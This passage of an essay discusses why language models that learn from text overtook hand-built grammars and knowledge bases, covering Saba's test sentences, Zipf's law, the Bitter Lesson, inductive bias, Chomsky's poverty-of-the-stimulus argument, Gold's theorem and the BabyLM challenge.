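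*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a later paper by Davis, Morgenstern, Gary Marcus and others, accepts that programs had beaten the test but denies that they had acquired common sense. The critics were right about the shortcuts, but those shortcuts are little evidence of how much common sense later models have. The prediction that only a program with human-like common sense could pass clearly failed.

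### Saba's sentences

Saba made the bolder prediction that language models will fail on certain sentences however large they become. In the first type, two expressions refer to the same thing but cannot replace each other. For example, Aristotle was the tutor of Alexander the Great, but someone who doubts the history books might say *Perhaps Aristotle was not the tutor of Alexander the Great*. GPT-4 accepted replacing *Aristotle* with *the tutor of Alexander the Great* in this sentence, which turns it into the absurd suggestion that Alexander's tutor may not have been his tutor.

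Logicians explain this by distinguishing what an expression refers to, its extension, from the way it picks that thing out, its intension. *Perhaps* invites the listener to consider other ways history could have gone. In some of them, Alexander's father hired somebody else. *Aristotle* still refers to Aristotle there, but *the tutor of Alexander the Great* refers to the other man, so the two expressions come apart. (The absurd sentence does have a sensible reading, that the man who actually was the tutor might not have been, so a fair question has to make clear which reading it means.)

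Saba thinks that neural networks must fail here because they handle only numbers and therefore only extensions, but this doesn't follow. The two expressions contain different words and give a network different vectors, so it need not treat them alike. A symbolic program also runs on a machine that handles only numbers. The flaw in Saba's argument, as in the strawman, is inferring what a system can represent from what it is made of.

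The second type depends on scope, like Montague's *Every student read a book*. In Saba's example, students take tourists to two museums. If *two museums* has wide scope, every tourist visits the same two museums. If *every tourist* has wide scope, each tourist visits two museums, but different tourists may visit different ones, so 30 tourists could visit as many as 60. Saba considers the second reading correct and faults GPT-4 for missing it. Grammar allows both, and the right answer depends on how one imagines the tour. A group that stays together would visit only two. *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (Saba, 2023) gives a clearer example, *A journalist from the BBC is always present in every civil war*. The model interpreted this as the same journalist every time, though hardly anyone would read it that way.

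The third type uses one noun in two senses at once, which linguists call copredication. In *That massive red book on the top shelf is written by Tolstoy*, the thing that is massive and red is a physical copy, while the thing that Tolstoy wrote is a text. In logic one might try

red(x) ∧ wroteBy(x, Tolstoy)

but then x has to be both a physical object and a piece of information. An ontology like SUMO, in which everything is either Physical or Abstract, needs two separate things and a relation between them. Saba told a model about a wet newspaper that fell off a table and then about the same newspaper firing its editor. The model agreed that *the wet newspaper that fell down off the table* could replace *my favorite newspaper* in the second sentence, so that a soggy bundle of paper fired the editor.

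Some of Saba's other examples ask about grammatical terms and have the same weakness as the request for a tree. He asked what *informed* modifies in *Mary gave a very informed talk* and marked the answer *talk* as wrong, because Mary is the one who is informed. Grammatically, however, *informed* does modify *talk*.

All these replies came from 2023 models, one per prompt, so they don't show how models of late 2026 would do. Saba wrote that the failures "can always be reproduced", a claim that is easy to check and that a single reliable model would refute. A good test would mix sentences that allow a replacement with sentences that do not. For example, *Aristotle was born in Stagira* remains true if one replaces *Aristotle* with *the tutor of Alexander the Great*, so a model that had merely learned to refuse every replacement would get it wrong.

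## Competing explanations of why learning from text won

By 2019 a language model could usually tell whether the trophy or the suitcase was too big, without the hand-written knowledge Lenat thought a program would need. Saba argues that this is because language has no established principles for hand-written knowledge to start from. Others have pointed to the labour of writing knowledge down, the number of rare patterns in language, the need to rank competing analyses, the use of a common score, the growth of data and computing power, and the priorities of research funders.

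Most of these explanations are compatible with each other, so the success of language models is weak evidence for any one over the others. Better evidence comes from chess programs, which had perfect principles to start from, and from word-counting models, which learned from text for decades but could not hold a conversation.

### Missing principles

Comparing language with subjects that had a good theory supports Saba's explanation. In a 1976 passage that Church quotes, Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, singled out two AI programs that rested on "deep theories". MACSYMA did algebra and calculus, and DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules. Weizenbaum thought most other AI programs, including ELIZA, were collections of tricks that seemed to work in the situations their builders had foreseen. MACSYMA was useful, and it used rules of calculus that mathematicians had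 established long before.

Builders of language programs had less theory to draw on. About fifty of them met in Wayne, Pennsylvania, in December 1988 to discuss how to measure their progress. Palmer and Finin (1989), in *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, reported that linguists had "very little to offer" on many questions of meaning and context. Linguists had fairly rigorous accounts of syntax, but little to say about efficient algorithms and even less about how different phenomena interact. A team that wanted its program to understand pronouns therefore first had to do some theoretical linguistics of its own.

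One of Palmer and Finin's examples comes from reports of equipment failures: *Replaced interlock switch with new one*. A program that keeps a database of installed parts has to work out what *one* refers to. Grammarians have a good principle that *one* stands for a noun or a longer expression already mentioned. But the principle allows both *switch* and *interlock switch*, and the database has to record which kind of part the mechanic installed. The general patterns of the English Resource Grammar also left most of the work undone.

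Linguists had principles, but these often narrowed the possibilities without picking one. They also had a great deal of detailed knowledge. Robert Moore (2009), in *What Do Computational Linguists Need to Know about Linguistics?*, accepted that learning from data was the best way forward, but argued that competent work still needs a thorough grounding in descriptive linguistics. That grounding helps researchers see where a particular statistical model will fail and what information to give it.

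Long before Saba, John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs who had supervised the team that developed the transistor, used similar reasoning to argue that engineers in every field should wait until scientists had laid the foundations. In a 1969 letter, he wrote that a general dictation machine was impossible unless it had an intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's. According to Liberman's *Fred Jelinek*, the letter stopped most American research on speech recognition. IBM carried on, and dictation programs became useful long before scientists had laid those foundations. This supports Saba's unstated fourth premise, that bottom-up work can do without established principles, but it doesn't show whether top-down work failed for lack of them.

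### The cost of writing things down

Someone has to spend time writing each item of hand-written knowledge, about eight minutes per assertion in Cyc's case. Text already exists because people wrote it for other reasons, and from the 1980s more and more of it was on computers. The Brown Corpus, with one million words, counted as large in the early 1980s. In 1993, Church and Robert Mercer wrote that many laboratories had hundreds of millions or even billions of words. Banko and Brill estimated in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001) that hundreds of billions of words were available online.

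Some text also contains the answers that a program should learn to give. Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, all then at Google, made this point central to their 2009 essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They used it to explain why speech recognition and translation had been the great successes of statistical language processing, although neither is easier than sorting documents by topic. People routinely transcribe speech and translate documents for their own purposes, which gives a program examples of both the input and the correct output. People rarely draw parse trees unless researchers pay them to. Predicting the next word has the same advantage as translation, and it works with any text because the text itself supplies the correct word.

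Bottom-up work has sometimes taken a lot of time or money, though. FrameNet's annotators needed decades, and IBM had to pay for its collection of parse trees. Still, the trees had an advantage over a hand-built grammar because ordinary people could draw them. Jelinek recalled that the annotators were Lancaster housewives led by a high-school drop-out. The core of the English Resource Grammar, by contrast, needed a handful of experts. Extra workers also help much more with trees than with rules, because a wrongly drawn tree spoils one example among thousands, while a badly written rule can affect every sentence it applies to.

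### Rare patterns

In most texts, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Linguists call this Zipf's law. Grammatical constructions and facts about the world seem to follow a broadly similar pattern, in which a few are very common and many are rare.

Suppose a language has a million patterns that follow Zipf's law exactly, and a team writes rules for them in order of frequency. The *k* most common patterns account for a share of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000) of all uses. If an average sentence contains ten independently chosen patterns, the chance that the team has covered all ten is that share to the power of ten.

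| Rules written | Uses covered | Ten-pattern sentences fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in work covers only another 16 per cent of uses. A project like this makes rapid progress at first, so its builders can easily believe they are nearly finished, which may partly explain why Lenat's forecasts were wrong. The assumptions are crude, but the construction counts in the English Resource Grammar's treebank have the same general shape.

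However, rare patterns are just as rare for a program that learns. Even with smoothing, a trigram model can only roughly estimate the probability of a sequence it has never seen. Counting patterns with a program is much faster than typing them in by hand, but the numbers in the table apply to any system that stores patterns one at a time. A learner can overcome this problem only by using common patterns to make sense of rare ones, as small neural networks did with *a beautiful five days*. The long tail is therefore a better explanation of why hand-built systems stalled than of why language models did not.

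### Preferences among analyses

A grammar can correctly allow 42 analyses of a sentence, but a program still has to choose one. In 1988, Church published an influential solution for single words. Every word in the sentence *I see a bird* is ambiguous in a large dictionary, which lists *see* as a noun (a bishop's see), *bird* as a verb (to watch birds), and *I* and *a* as names of letters. In real text, hardly any of these words are ambiguous. In the Brown Corpus, for example, *a* is an article more than 20,000 times and almost never anything else. Church's program labelled each word using such counts and counts of which parts of speech follow each other.

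Ten years earlier, Church had held the opposite view. While Church was writing a dissertation about grammars for speech, Liberman suggested collecting some transcriptions and using them to attach probabilities to the rules. According to Liberman, Church's reply included a saying of one of his professors: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake."

Developers can write preferences by hand, as Cyc's did at first, but they struggle to find the right numbers. People can usually judge whether a sentence is acceptable, but they are poor at estimating how much more common one reading is than another. A corpus supplies that information directly, so learning from examples does have an advantage in this part of the job.

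Hand-built grammars lacked preferences among possible parses. This was a serious fault, but their builders could repair it without discarding the rules. With a ranking model trained on examples, the English Resource Grammar could compete with the best learned parsers.

### A score on shared data

Pierce complained in 1969 that people built elaborate speech systems, spent a great deal of money and learned nothing definite. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". Liberman thinks Jelinek solved this problem. Jelinek's group compared programs on the same training and test data, using a score a computer could calculate. Charles Wayne adopted the idea for a speech programme he started in 1986 at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and had different laboratories compete on the same task.

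Many researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But newcomers got a well-defined problem and the data to work on it, and Wayne could show his superiors steady progress even when there was no product to sell. Liberman credits the method with letting hundreds of small improvements build up, until by 2010 speech recognition and translation were good enough for many uses.

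When people met in Wayne in 1988, there were few working systems, and most groups could compare a program only with its own earlier versions, according to Palmer and Finin. They learned from a trial on short messages the following June that a program that handled 60 per cent of the linguistic phenomena, but coped with whatever input it received, could score higher than one that handled 80 per cent under ideal conditions.

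Scoring probably helps statistical programs more than hand-built ones, because a statistical program can adjust its parameters overnight to do better on examples, while a grammar writer has to read through the failures and decide what to change. But people with hand-written rules could enter competitions too, so scoring alone cannot explain who won. Pierce also distrusted percentages, because a recognizer that was 95 per cent correct under one set of conditions could do much worse under another.

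The lack of agreed principles did matter, but indirectly. The researchers in Wayne found syntax the easiest part of language to score. Meaning was the hardest, because they could not agree on what a correct representation of a sentence's meaning should contain, and without that agreement nobody could write an answer key. Predicting the next word does not require such an agreement.

### More data and computation

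In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft had limited time to improve a grammar checker, and could either look for a better learning method or give an existing one more text. They worked on words that writers confuse, such as *then* and *than* or *to*, *two* and *too*. A program was given a sentence with one of these words blanked out and had to choose the right one. Well-edited text already contains the correct word, so nobody had to label the answers by hand.

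Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, literature, scientific abstracts and government transcripts, a thousand times as much as anyone had used for this task. They trained four learning methods on growing portions of it and tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* that were not in the training text. Averaged over ten sets of words, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the text grew tenfold, and it was still rising at a billion words. One of the four methods used only the word before the blank and the word after it.

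They also tried to supplement a small amount of text with known answers. They trained ten versions of a program on one million words, had them guess the blanked-out words in a much larger corpus, and used the guesses all ten agreed on as further training examples.

| Training text | *then / than* | *among / between* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words with correct answers | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| The same, plus guesses up to 10 million words | 96.2% | 83.4% |
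| The same, plus guesses up to 100 million words | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| The same, plus guesses up to 500 million words | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| 1 billion words with correct answers | 98.8% | 90.2% |

With correct answers, a thousand times as much text cut errors by about two-thirds for the first pair and nearly half for the second. With guessed answers, accuracy rose slightly and then fell as text was added. Without the agreement test, accuracy fell to 76 and 53 per cent at 500 million words. More text therefore helped only when it carried reliable information about the task. Banko and Brill said that few problems come with ready-made answers, and that nobody was likely to draw parse trees for a billion words soon.

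Halevy and his colleagues drew the bolder conclusion in 2009 that simple models with a lot of data always beat more elaborate models with less. This was a fair summary of the previous ten years, but the models that took over in the next ten were far more elaborate and also had a lot of data.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist best known for his work on reinforcement learning, generalised the point to the whole of AI in a short essay of March 2019, *The Bitter Lesson*. He described a pattern that he thought had repeated itself for seventy years:

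1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
2. This helps in the short run, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way.
4. A breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which uses growing computing power for search and learning.

Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Chess matters for Saba's argument because its rules are complete, exact and known to everybody. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through enormous numbers of possible moves. If hand-written knowledge of strategy lost out to computing power even in chess, the reason was not a lack of principles. Searching from known rules is not a bottom-up method, so if Sutton is right, computation can decide the outcome whether the work is bottom-up or top-down.

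But Deep Blue also relied on human knowledge, since it judged positions using thousands of features that its designers had chosen with the help of strong players. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that human ingenuity in machine learning had moved into designing networks and preparing data. Sutton's pattern is also clearer in hindsight, and nobody in 1990 could have used it to choose which general method to apply computing power to.

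### Funding, fashion and the departing linguists

Funding for language research has risen and fallen abruptly, and for long periods it went to the top-down side. The field grew out of machine translation in the 1940s. According to Hirst (2013), the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed in an influential 1949 memorandum to use a logical structure that all languages were supposed to share. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee led by Pierce, persuaded the US government to stop funding translation research. Its report also recommended basic research in linguistics, which it compared to particle physics.

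The next collapse in AI helped the statisticians. Special-purpose AI computers stopped selling in 1987, expert systems disappointed their buyers, and a large US defence programme cancelled new spending on AI in 1988. Church remembers that this made colleagues receptive to anything that promised reliable results. He and his allies chose modest problems, such as labelling parts of speech, over harder ones. "All we wanted was a seat at the table," he writes. In 1993 they started a small workshop on very large corpora, which grew into one of the field's main conferences.

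Hall, Jurafsky and Manning roughly measured the shift to statistical methods in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, using some 12,500 papers on computational linguistics. Their program finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers, treats each group as a topic and estimates how much of each year's writing belongs to it. The topic with words such as *model*, *probability* and *distribution* began to grow in 1988. The share of writing about meaning fell steeply between 1978 and 2001.

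Six of the ten 1988 papers that best fitted the new statistical topics were about speech or written by people who had already published on it. Speech recognition belonged to electrical engineering, where probability was routine, so statistical methods reached computational linguistics partly from a neighbouring profession that had never accepted Chomsky's objections. Hall and colleagues also found a huge rise in papers on speech between 1989 and 1994, which coincided with a series of DARPA workshops, so a topic's share of papers depends partly on who funds meetings. Separate surveys of the field's main conference, by Jelinek and Robert Moore, showed the same turn towards statistical work, and in 2011 Church saw no end to it.

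Moore had changed his own mind. In recollections that the blog Compact System (2010) reproduced, he described hearing Jelinek speak in 1984. Moore had grown up with formal grammars and was sure Jelinek's approach "could not possibly be useful". About five years later he began to meet Jelinek regularly, often at DARPA meetings.

Jelinek's remark about firing linguists belongs to this period, but its origin is uncertain. Church quotes it as "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up" and dates it to 1988. Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* traces that wording to a textbook by Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin, who relied on Jelinek's own memory. Jelinek recalled making the remark at the workshop in Wayne, where he did give a talk about scoring parsers, but the workshop's published report does not contain it. In *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, Cox (2010) noted that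 Jelinek seemed to give the talk as the source in his 2004 lecture *Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists*, and wondered whether the talk had ever appeared in print. The speech researcher Roger Moore remembered a harsher version from a workshop in 1985: "Every time we fire a phonetician/linguist, the performance of our system goes up".

Jelinek may well have used the joke more than once. The milder wording fits the facts better, because the three linguists on loan to his group went back to their old department around 1978. In any version, the remark is very weak evidence about linguistics, because the group's results were improving throughout those years and would have gone up after almost anyone left.

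Institutional factors such as funding and fashion can explain when the field turned to learning from data, but not why the change lasted. Church thought the field swung between theory and data about every twenty years, and suggested that theory might be due to return in the 2010s. That forecast would have been reasonable if funding and fashion had been the main causes. Instead, the field moved to neural networks that learn even more from data and use even less linguistic theory.

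### Two models that learned from text

The most informative comparison is between two bottom-up systems. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, published in 2007 by Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google, described an n-gram model built by counting sequences of up to five words in as many as two trillion words of text. It stored up to 300 billion of these sequences. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, learned from 300 billion tokens and has 175 billion weights. The older model had more than six times as much text and more stored numbers. It improved Google's translations but could not answer a question or summarise a page, both of which GPT-3 could do, though unreliably.

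Both models used existing text rather than starting from principles of grammar. Both gave graded preferences, and researchers could score both by their predictions. Since both were built bottom-up, that approach does not explain why GPT-3 was so much more capable.

The n-gram model's weakness was that it could use only the last four words. In theory, longer sequences would fix this. Church mentions a theorem based on Claude Shannon's work, which people in the 1950s took to mean that counts of long enough sequences capture everything there is to know about a text. But a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 10³⁷ sequences of ten words, and nearly every ten-word sequence in a new article is one nobody has written before, so the table of counts would have no entry for it.

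More text cannot make up for a model that is unable to represent the pattern in it. Church gives an example from comments that AT&T's telephone operators had collected, which annotators marked as good or bad for the company. Calling something *Mickey Mouse*, meaning shoddy, was bad news if it referred to AT&T and good news if it referred to a competitor. Suppose that praise works the other way round, and that a program adds a weight *a* for an insult, a weight *b* if the comment is about AT&T, and a constant *c*. A positive total means good news. The program then needs

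- *a* + *b* + *c* < 0 for an insult to AT&T;
- *a* + *c* > 0 for an insult to a competitor;
- *b* + *c* > 0 for praise of AT&T;
- *c* < 0 for praise of a competitor.

Adding the first and last lines gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* < 0, and adding the middle two gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* > 0. No weights satisfy both, so no number of labelled comments would help. A network with one intermediate layer can solve the problem, for example with one unit that detects insults to competitors and another that detects praise of AT&T.

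The models differed even more in computing power than in design. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Counting two trillion words would take 2 × 10¹⁵, less than a hundred-millionth as many, even on a generous estimate of a thousand operations per word. But extra computing power would not have helped the n-gram model, because its training ends once the program has counted everything. A transformer can keep adjusting its weights, and a larger one makes better predictions from the same text. The benefit of more computation therefore depends on the architecture, and this comparison cannot separate their effects.

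| Proposed cause | Hand-built grammar | Google's n-gram model | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no stated principles of grammar | No | Yes | Yes |
| Takes its knowledge from existing text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Handles rare patterns | One rule at a time | Falls back on shorter sequences | Generalises from similar patterns |
| Has graded preferences | Only with a ranking model | Yes | Yes |
| Has a score on shared data | From about 1990 | Yes | Yes |
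| Improves with more data and computation | Hardly | With data | With both |
| Had institutional support | Until the late 1980s | Yes | Yes |

The two learned models differ only in the rows on rare patterns and on data and computation. Working bottom-up explains why a program could use existing text at all, and therefore why people didn't have to write rules and guess at preferences. It does not explain why one such program only produced better translations while another could also answer questions.

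The comparison also bears on Saba's conclusion that success did not depend on whether knowledge was stored as symbols or in networks. An n-gram table is symbolic, since anyone can look up a sequence and read its count, and GPT-3 is not. Both learn bottom-up from text, but GPT-3, which stores its knowledge in weights, did far better. However, an n-gram table is a weak test of symbolic methods because it has no phrases, categories or rules. A symbolic program that learned all of these from raw text and could make use of 10²³ operations would be a much fairer test, but nobody has built one.

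## Whether learning from text needs no prior principles

A program that learns from examples has to assume something, because any finite set of examples fits many different generalisations. This applies even to GPT-3, which learned English although nobody had stated a principle of grammar for it. GPT-3's success seems to confirm Saba's unstated fourth premise, that bottom-up work needs no established general principles, but Saba's argument depends on whether the program's assumptions are principles, and whether they are about language.

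### Five kinds of verb and eight rules

English speakers say *give the library a book* but hardly ever *donate the library a book*. Suppose a learner trying to work out which verbs allow this pattern describes each verb by three yes-or-no features: whether it has one syllable, whether it is Germanic rather than Latin in origin, and whether it describes a change of owner. That makes eight kinds of verb. The learner has heard how speakers treat five of these kinds and has to predict the other three.

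If a rule can allow or forbid the pattern separately for each of the eight kinds, there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Eight of them agree with all five observations. For each unheard kind, four of those eight rules allow the pattern and four forbid it, so a learner with no preference among rules has no basis for a prediction. A sixth observation leaves four rules, which again split evenly on each of the two remaining kinds. The learner can narrow the rules to one only by hearing all eight kinds, which leaves no kinds to predict.

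The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this argument in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. By *bias*, now called inductive bias, he meant any reason for preferring one generalisation to another apart from its fit with the examples. Suppose the learner prefers rules that mention only one feature, and the five observations fit the rule that Germanic verbs allow the pattern. No other one-feature rule can fit them too, because any two such rules disagree about at least four kinds of verb and only three are unobserved. The learner can now predict all three, and its predictions will be roughly right for English because English approximately follows this rule.

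Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a more general result, one of the "no free lunch" theorems. If every possible pattern counts equally, any two learning methods do equally well on average on cases outside their training data. In the example, any set of guesses about the three remaining kinds gets 1.5 of them right on average across the eight rules. The theorem also covers cross-validation, which picks the method that does best on examples held back from training, much as IBM picked its smoothing weights. On average, cross-validation does no better than picking the method that does worst on those examples.

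This does not prove that all methods are equally good at learning English, because the average gives equal weight to all 256 rules. Most of those rules have no recognisable pattern, whereas real languages are far from random. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) also discusses "free lunch" theorems, which establish that some methods do have a priori advantages.

The no-free-lunch theorem also doesn't prove that each subject needs its own principles, although people often use it that way. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) argues that one universal bias, a preference for simple explanations, could work in every interesting subject. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, object that the theorems treat a learning method as purely data-driven. Many standard methods are better understood as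 procedures that also need the user to supply a model containing the assumptions for the task. The IBM group, for example, had to decide that the two preceding words were enough to predict the next one.

### What a language model starts with

The designers of a language model make at least five choices before training begins.

| Choice | Usual version | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Frequent strings of characters become units | Text is made of pieces that recur |
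| Architecture | Layers of attention over earlier tokens | Any earlier token may matter, and the same calculations work at every position |
| Objective | Predict the next token | Whatever the model should learn helps with prediction |
| Optimiser | Many small changes to random weights | Gradual improvement leads to a good solution |
| Data | Selected web pages, books and computer code | The text is a fair sample of what the model should handle |

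Few of these assumptions are specific to language. Engineers use nearly the same architecture and optimiser for images and for protein sequences. Tokens are the most specific to language, because developers usually build them from written words, but a program chooses them by frequency, without a rule that *-ed* marks the past tense.

The biases are also of a different kind from Chomsky's. A universal grammar with 20 switches sets a hard limit, because it excludes every language that no setting produces. Futrell and Mahowald describe the biases of large networks as soft constraints, which make some solutions easier to reach without excluding the others. In an experiment that shows the difference, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks memorised every label. The same kinds of network, trained on correct labels, classified new photographs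 well. Because these networks could also have memorised random labels, their limits cannot explain why they generalised. The explanation has to lie in which solutions training tends to find.

Engineers who train language models rely on established principles at least as general as any in physics, including Bayes' rule, information theory and the chain rule of calculus. Premise 4 is false if it means that bottom-up work needs no principles at all. But Saba's third premise is about language and thought, so his argument requires only that bottom-up work can do without established principles about those subjects.

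### Text as a record of what people know

One objection to this narrower claim is that the text already contains the knowledge. Richard Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* warned against building human knowledge into programs, raised it in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models use massive amounts of computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) summarises his complaint as being that language models rely on human data, which cannot grow along with computing power. In it, Patel replies that learning by imitation complements learning from experience.

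Sutton has a point that the knowledge comes from people. Someone who writes *she gave the library a book* knows that *give* allows this pattern, and a billion such sentences contain a great deal of knowledge of English. By contrast, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go in 2017 from the rules and from games against itself, without any human games. Nobody has built a program that learns English this way, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because English is defined by how its speakers use it.

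However, the people who wrote the text did not have to state what they knew. Lenat's team had to state that a person must be alive to hear news, while novelists follow that rule without putting it into words. Bottom-up work therefore depends on people who know a language, but not on anyone who has worked out its principles.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Children also learn from speakers who know the language, but Chomsky argued that what they hear cannot be enough. His best-known example is how English turns statements into questions. *Anna can swim* becomes *Can Anna swim?* A child could explain this by either of two rules:

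- **Word order:** move the first auxiliary verb (*can*, *will*, *does* and so on) to the front.
- **Structure:** move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front.

The rules give different results for *The girl who can swim will win*. The structural rule produces *Will the girl who can swim win?* and the word-order rule produces *Can the girl who swim will win?* The argument from the poverty of the stimulus then runs as follows:

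1. The simple questions that children hear fit both rules.
2. Sentences that would decide between the rules are so rare that a child may never hear one.
3. Children use the structural rule anyway.
4. So children must start with something that favours it.
5. That something is an inborn constraint that rules of grammar refer to structure.

The evidence for step 3 is good. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had children aged three to five put such questions to a Jabba the Hutt doll. The children made many mistakes, such as using an auxiliary twice, but they did not make the mistake that the word-order rule predicts.

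Step 2 is more doubtful. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz disputed it in 2002, as McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) note in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*. Step 4 is hard to deny, given Mitchell's argument that every learner needs some bias. The main dispute is over step 5, because a more general bias might have the same effect. In 2011 Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier gave a statistical learner a choice between phrase structure and plain word order, and it selected phrase structure.

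### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a proof that many people took as mathematical support for Chomsky. In the proof, a learner hears an endless series of grammatical sentences, in which every sentence of the language eventually appears. After each sentence, it guesses which language it is hearing. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.

Consider a family of tiny languages. In L₁ one can say only *very good*. In L₂ one can also say *very very good*, in L₃ one can use up to three *very*s, and so on. In L∞ there is no limit. Suppose some learner could identify all of these. A malicious teacher could then defeat it:

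1. Repeat *very good* until the learner guesses L₁. It must do so eventually, or it would fail on L₁.
2. Add *very very good* and repeat it until the learner guesses L₂.
3. Continue in this way for ever.

The learner eventually hears every sentence of L∞, but it never stops changing its guess, so it fails on L∞. Therefore, no learner can identify every language in the family. Each class in the Chomsky hierarchy contains all these languages, so no learner can identify every finite-state language, let alone every context-free one.

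One response is that children must start with a smaller set of candidates. Johnson (2004) values the theorem as a case study because it is easy to see what it does and does not prove. The theorem's conclusion depends on four assumptions: the learner gets no information about which sentences are ungrammatical, the sentences may come in the least helpful order, the final guess must be exactly right, and the learner must succeed on every language in the set.

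The result changes if sentences arrive at random with fixed frequencies. Suppose that speakers of L∞ add each further *very* with a probability of one half, so that a quarter of their sentences have three or more *very*s. The probability that 50 of their sentences all have two or fewer is (3/4)⁵⁰, which is less than one in a million. A learner who hears 50 sentences with no more than two therefore has strong evidence for L₂. In 1969 James Horning proved that a learner using frequencies this way can identify probabilistic context-free grammars from grammatical sentences alone. Language models also learn from frequencies, and they don't have to get a language exactly right, so Gold's theorem does not limit them.

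### Teaching networks to ask questions

McCoy, Frank and Linzen tested step 5 with recurrent networks, which came before transformers and keep a running summary of the text they read. They generated sentences such as *my walrus can giggle* from a fragment of English with a 66-word vocabulary, and trained the networks either to repeat a sentence or to turn it into a question. The 120,000 training examples included statements with a clause attached to the subject, such as *my walrus that will eat can giggle*, but never the matching questions. Both rules therefore fitted every training example. The researchers then tested which auxiliary the networks would put first in the missing questions.

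McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of six neural network designs, starting each copy from different random weights. Most designs failed, and one of these chose the first auxiliary nearly 100 per cent of the time. However, one design with an early form of attention strongly preferred the correct auxiliary. Futrell and Mahowald leave out this exception when they summarise the study as finding a rule based on word order. Copies of the same design often behaved differently. All six designs did better when the auxiliaries were *do* and *does*, which agree with the subject and so give another clue to the sentence's structure.

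*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) compared transformers with recurrent networks on the same kind of task, and the transformers also followed word order. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found that the result depended mostly on the training objective. The earlier experiments had scored the networks only on the question they produced. Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers to predict every word of both the statement and the question, as a language model does. These networks chose the right auxiliary about 75 per cent of the time on average, and some copies did so every time. The best of the four other objectives reached 60 per cent, and only after the researchers had tried many network sizes.

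Ahuja and colleagues think that predicting the whole text rewards a compact description of it. A phrase-structure grammar can describe noun phrases once and use the description for both subjects and objects, whereas a finite-state grammar has to describe them separately in each position. To check this, they scored grammars of both kinds for simplicity and fit with the data on a simpler task. The transformers learned the structural rule where the phrase-structure grammar scored higher, but failed to learn it in a case where the finite-state grammar did. A general preference for simple descriptions would explain both results, without a principle about questions or English.

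However, the preference for the structural rule was weak. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained network that was right only 30 per cent of the time and switched off some of its attention calculations. The rest of the network then chose correctly every time. Switching off a different set left a network that always followed word order. The full network contained both smaller networks for most of its training. Children seem to prefer the structural rule much more strongly. The sentences in the study were also artificial and very regular. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained networks to predict the next word of real speech to children, and the questions the networks produced fitted the word-order rule better than the structural one.

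### As many words as a child hears

The amount of training text matters because a learner's built-in biases make less difference when the data determine nearly everything it learns. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, whereas Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A child would need well over a million years to encounter that much text at the same rate. The success of a model like Llama 3 therefore shows very little about whether a child could learn language without inborn grammar.

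Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to train good models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) lists two aims for the challenge, cheaper training and experiments that apply better to people. The 2026 challenge also covers Dutch and Chinese, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026).

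*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word version learned by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next word, and changed which words it hid as training progressed. Other strong entries combined the two objectives. All contestants have the same word limit, so to do better they have to improve what the learner brings to the text. The rules also allow ten passes through the text and any amount of computation, so the comparison with children is loose.

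Speech addressed to children is not obviously better training material than other text. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a study of English, French and German in which such speech did not consistently help models learn grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026) used transcripts of videos of individual children aged 6 to 36 months. With more of this speech, models improved acceptably on grammar but less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text. Results also varied substantially from child to child. Earlier experiments with *let alone*, in which small models learned the grammar but not the meaning, fit this pattern. Toddlers can also see what people are talking about, which a transcript does not capture.

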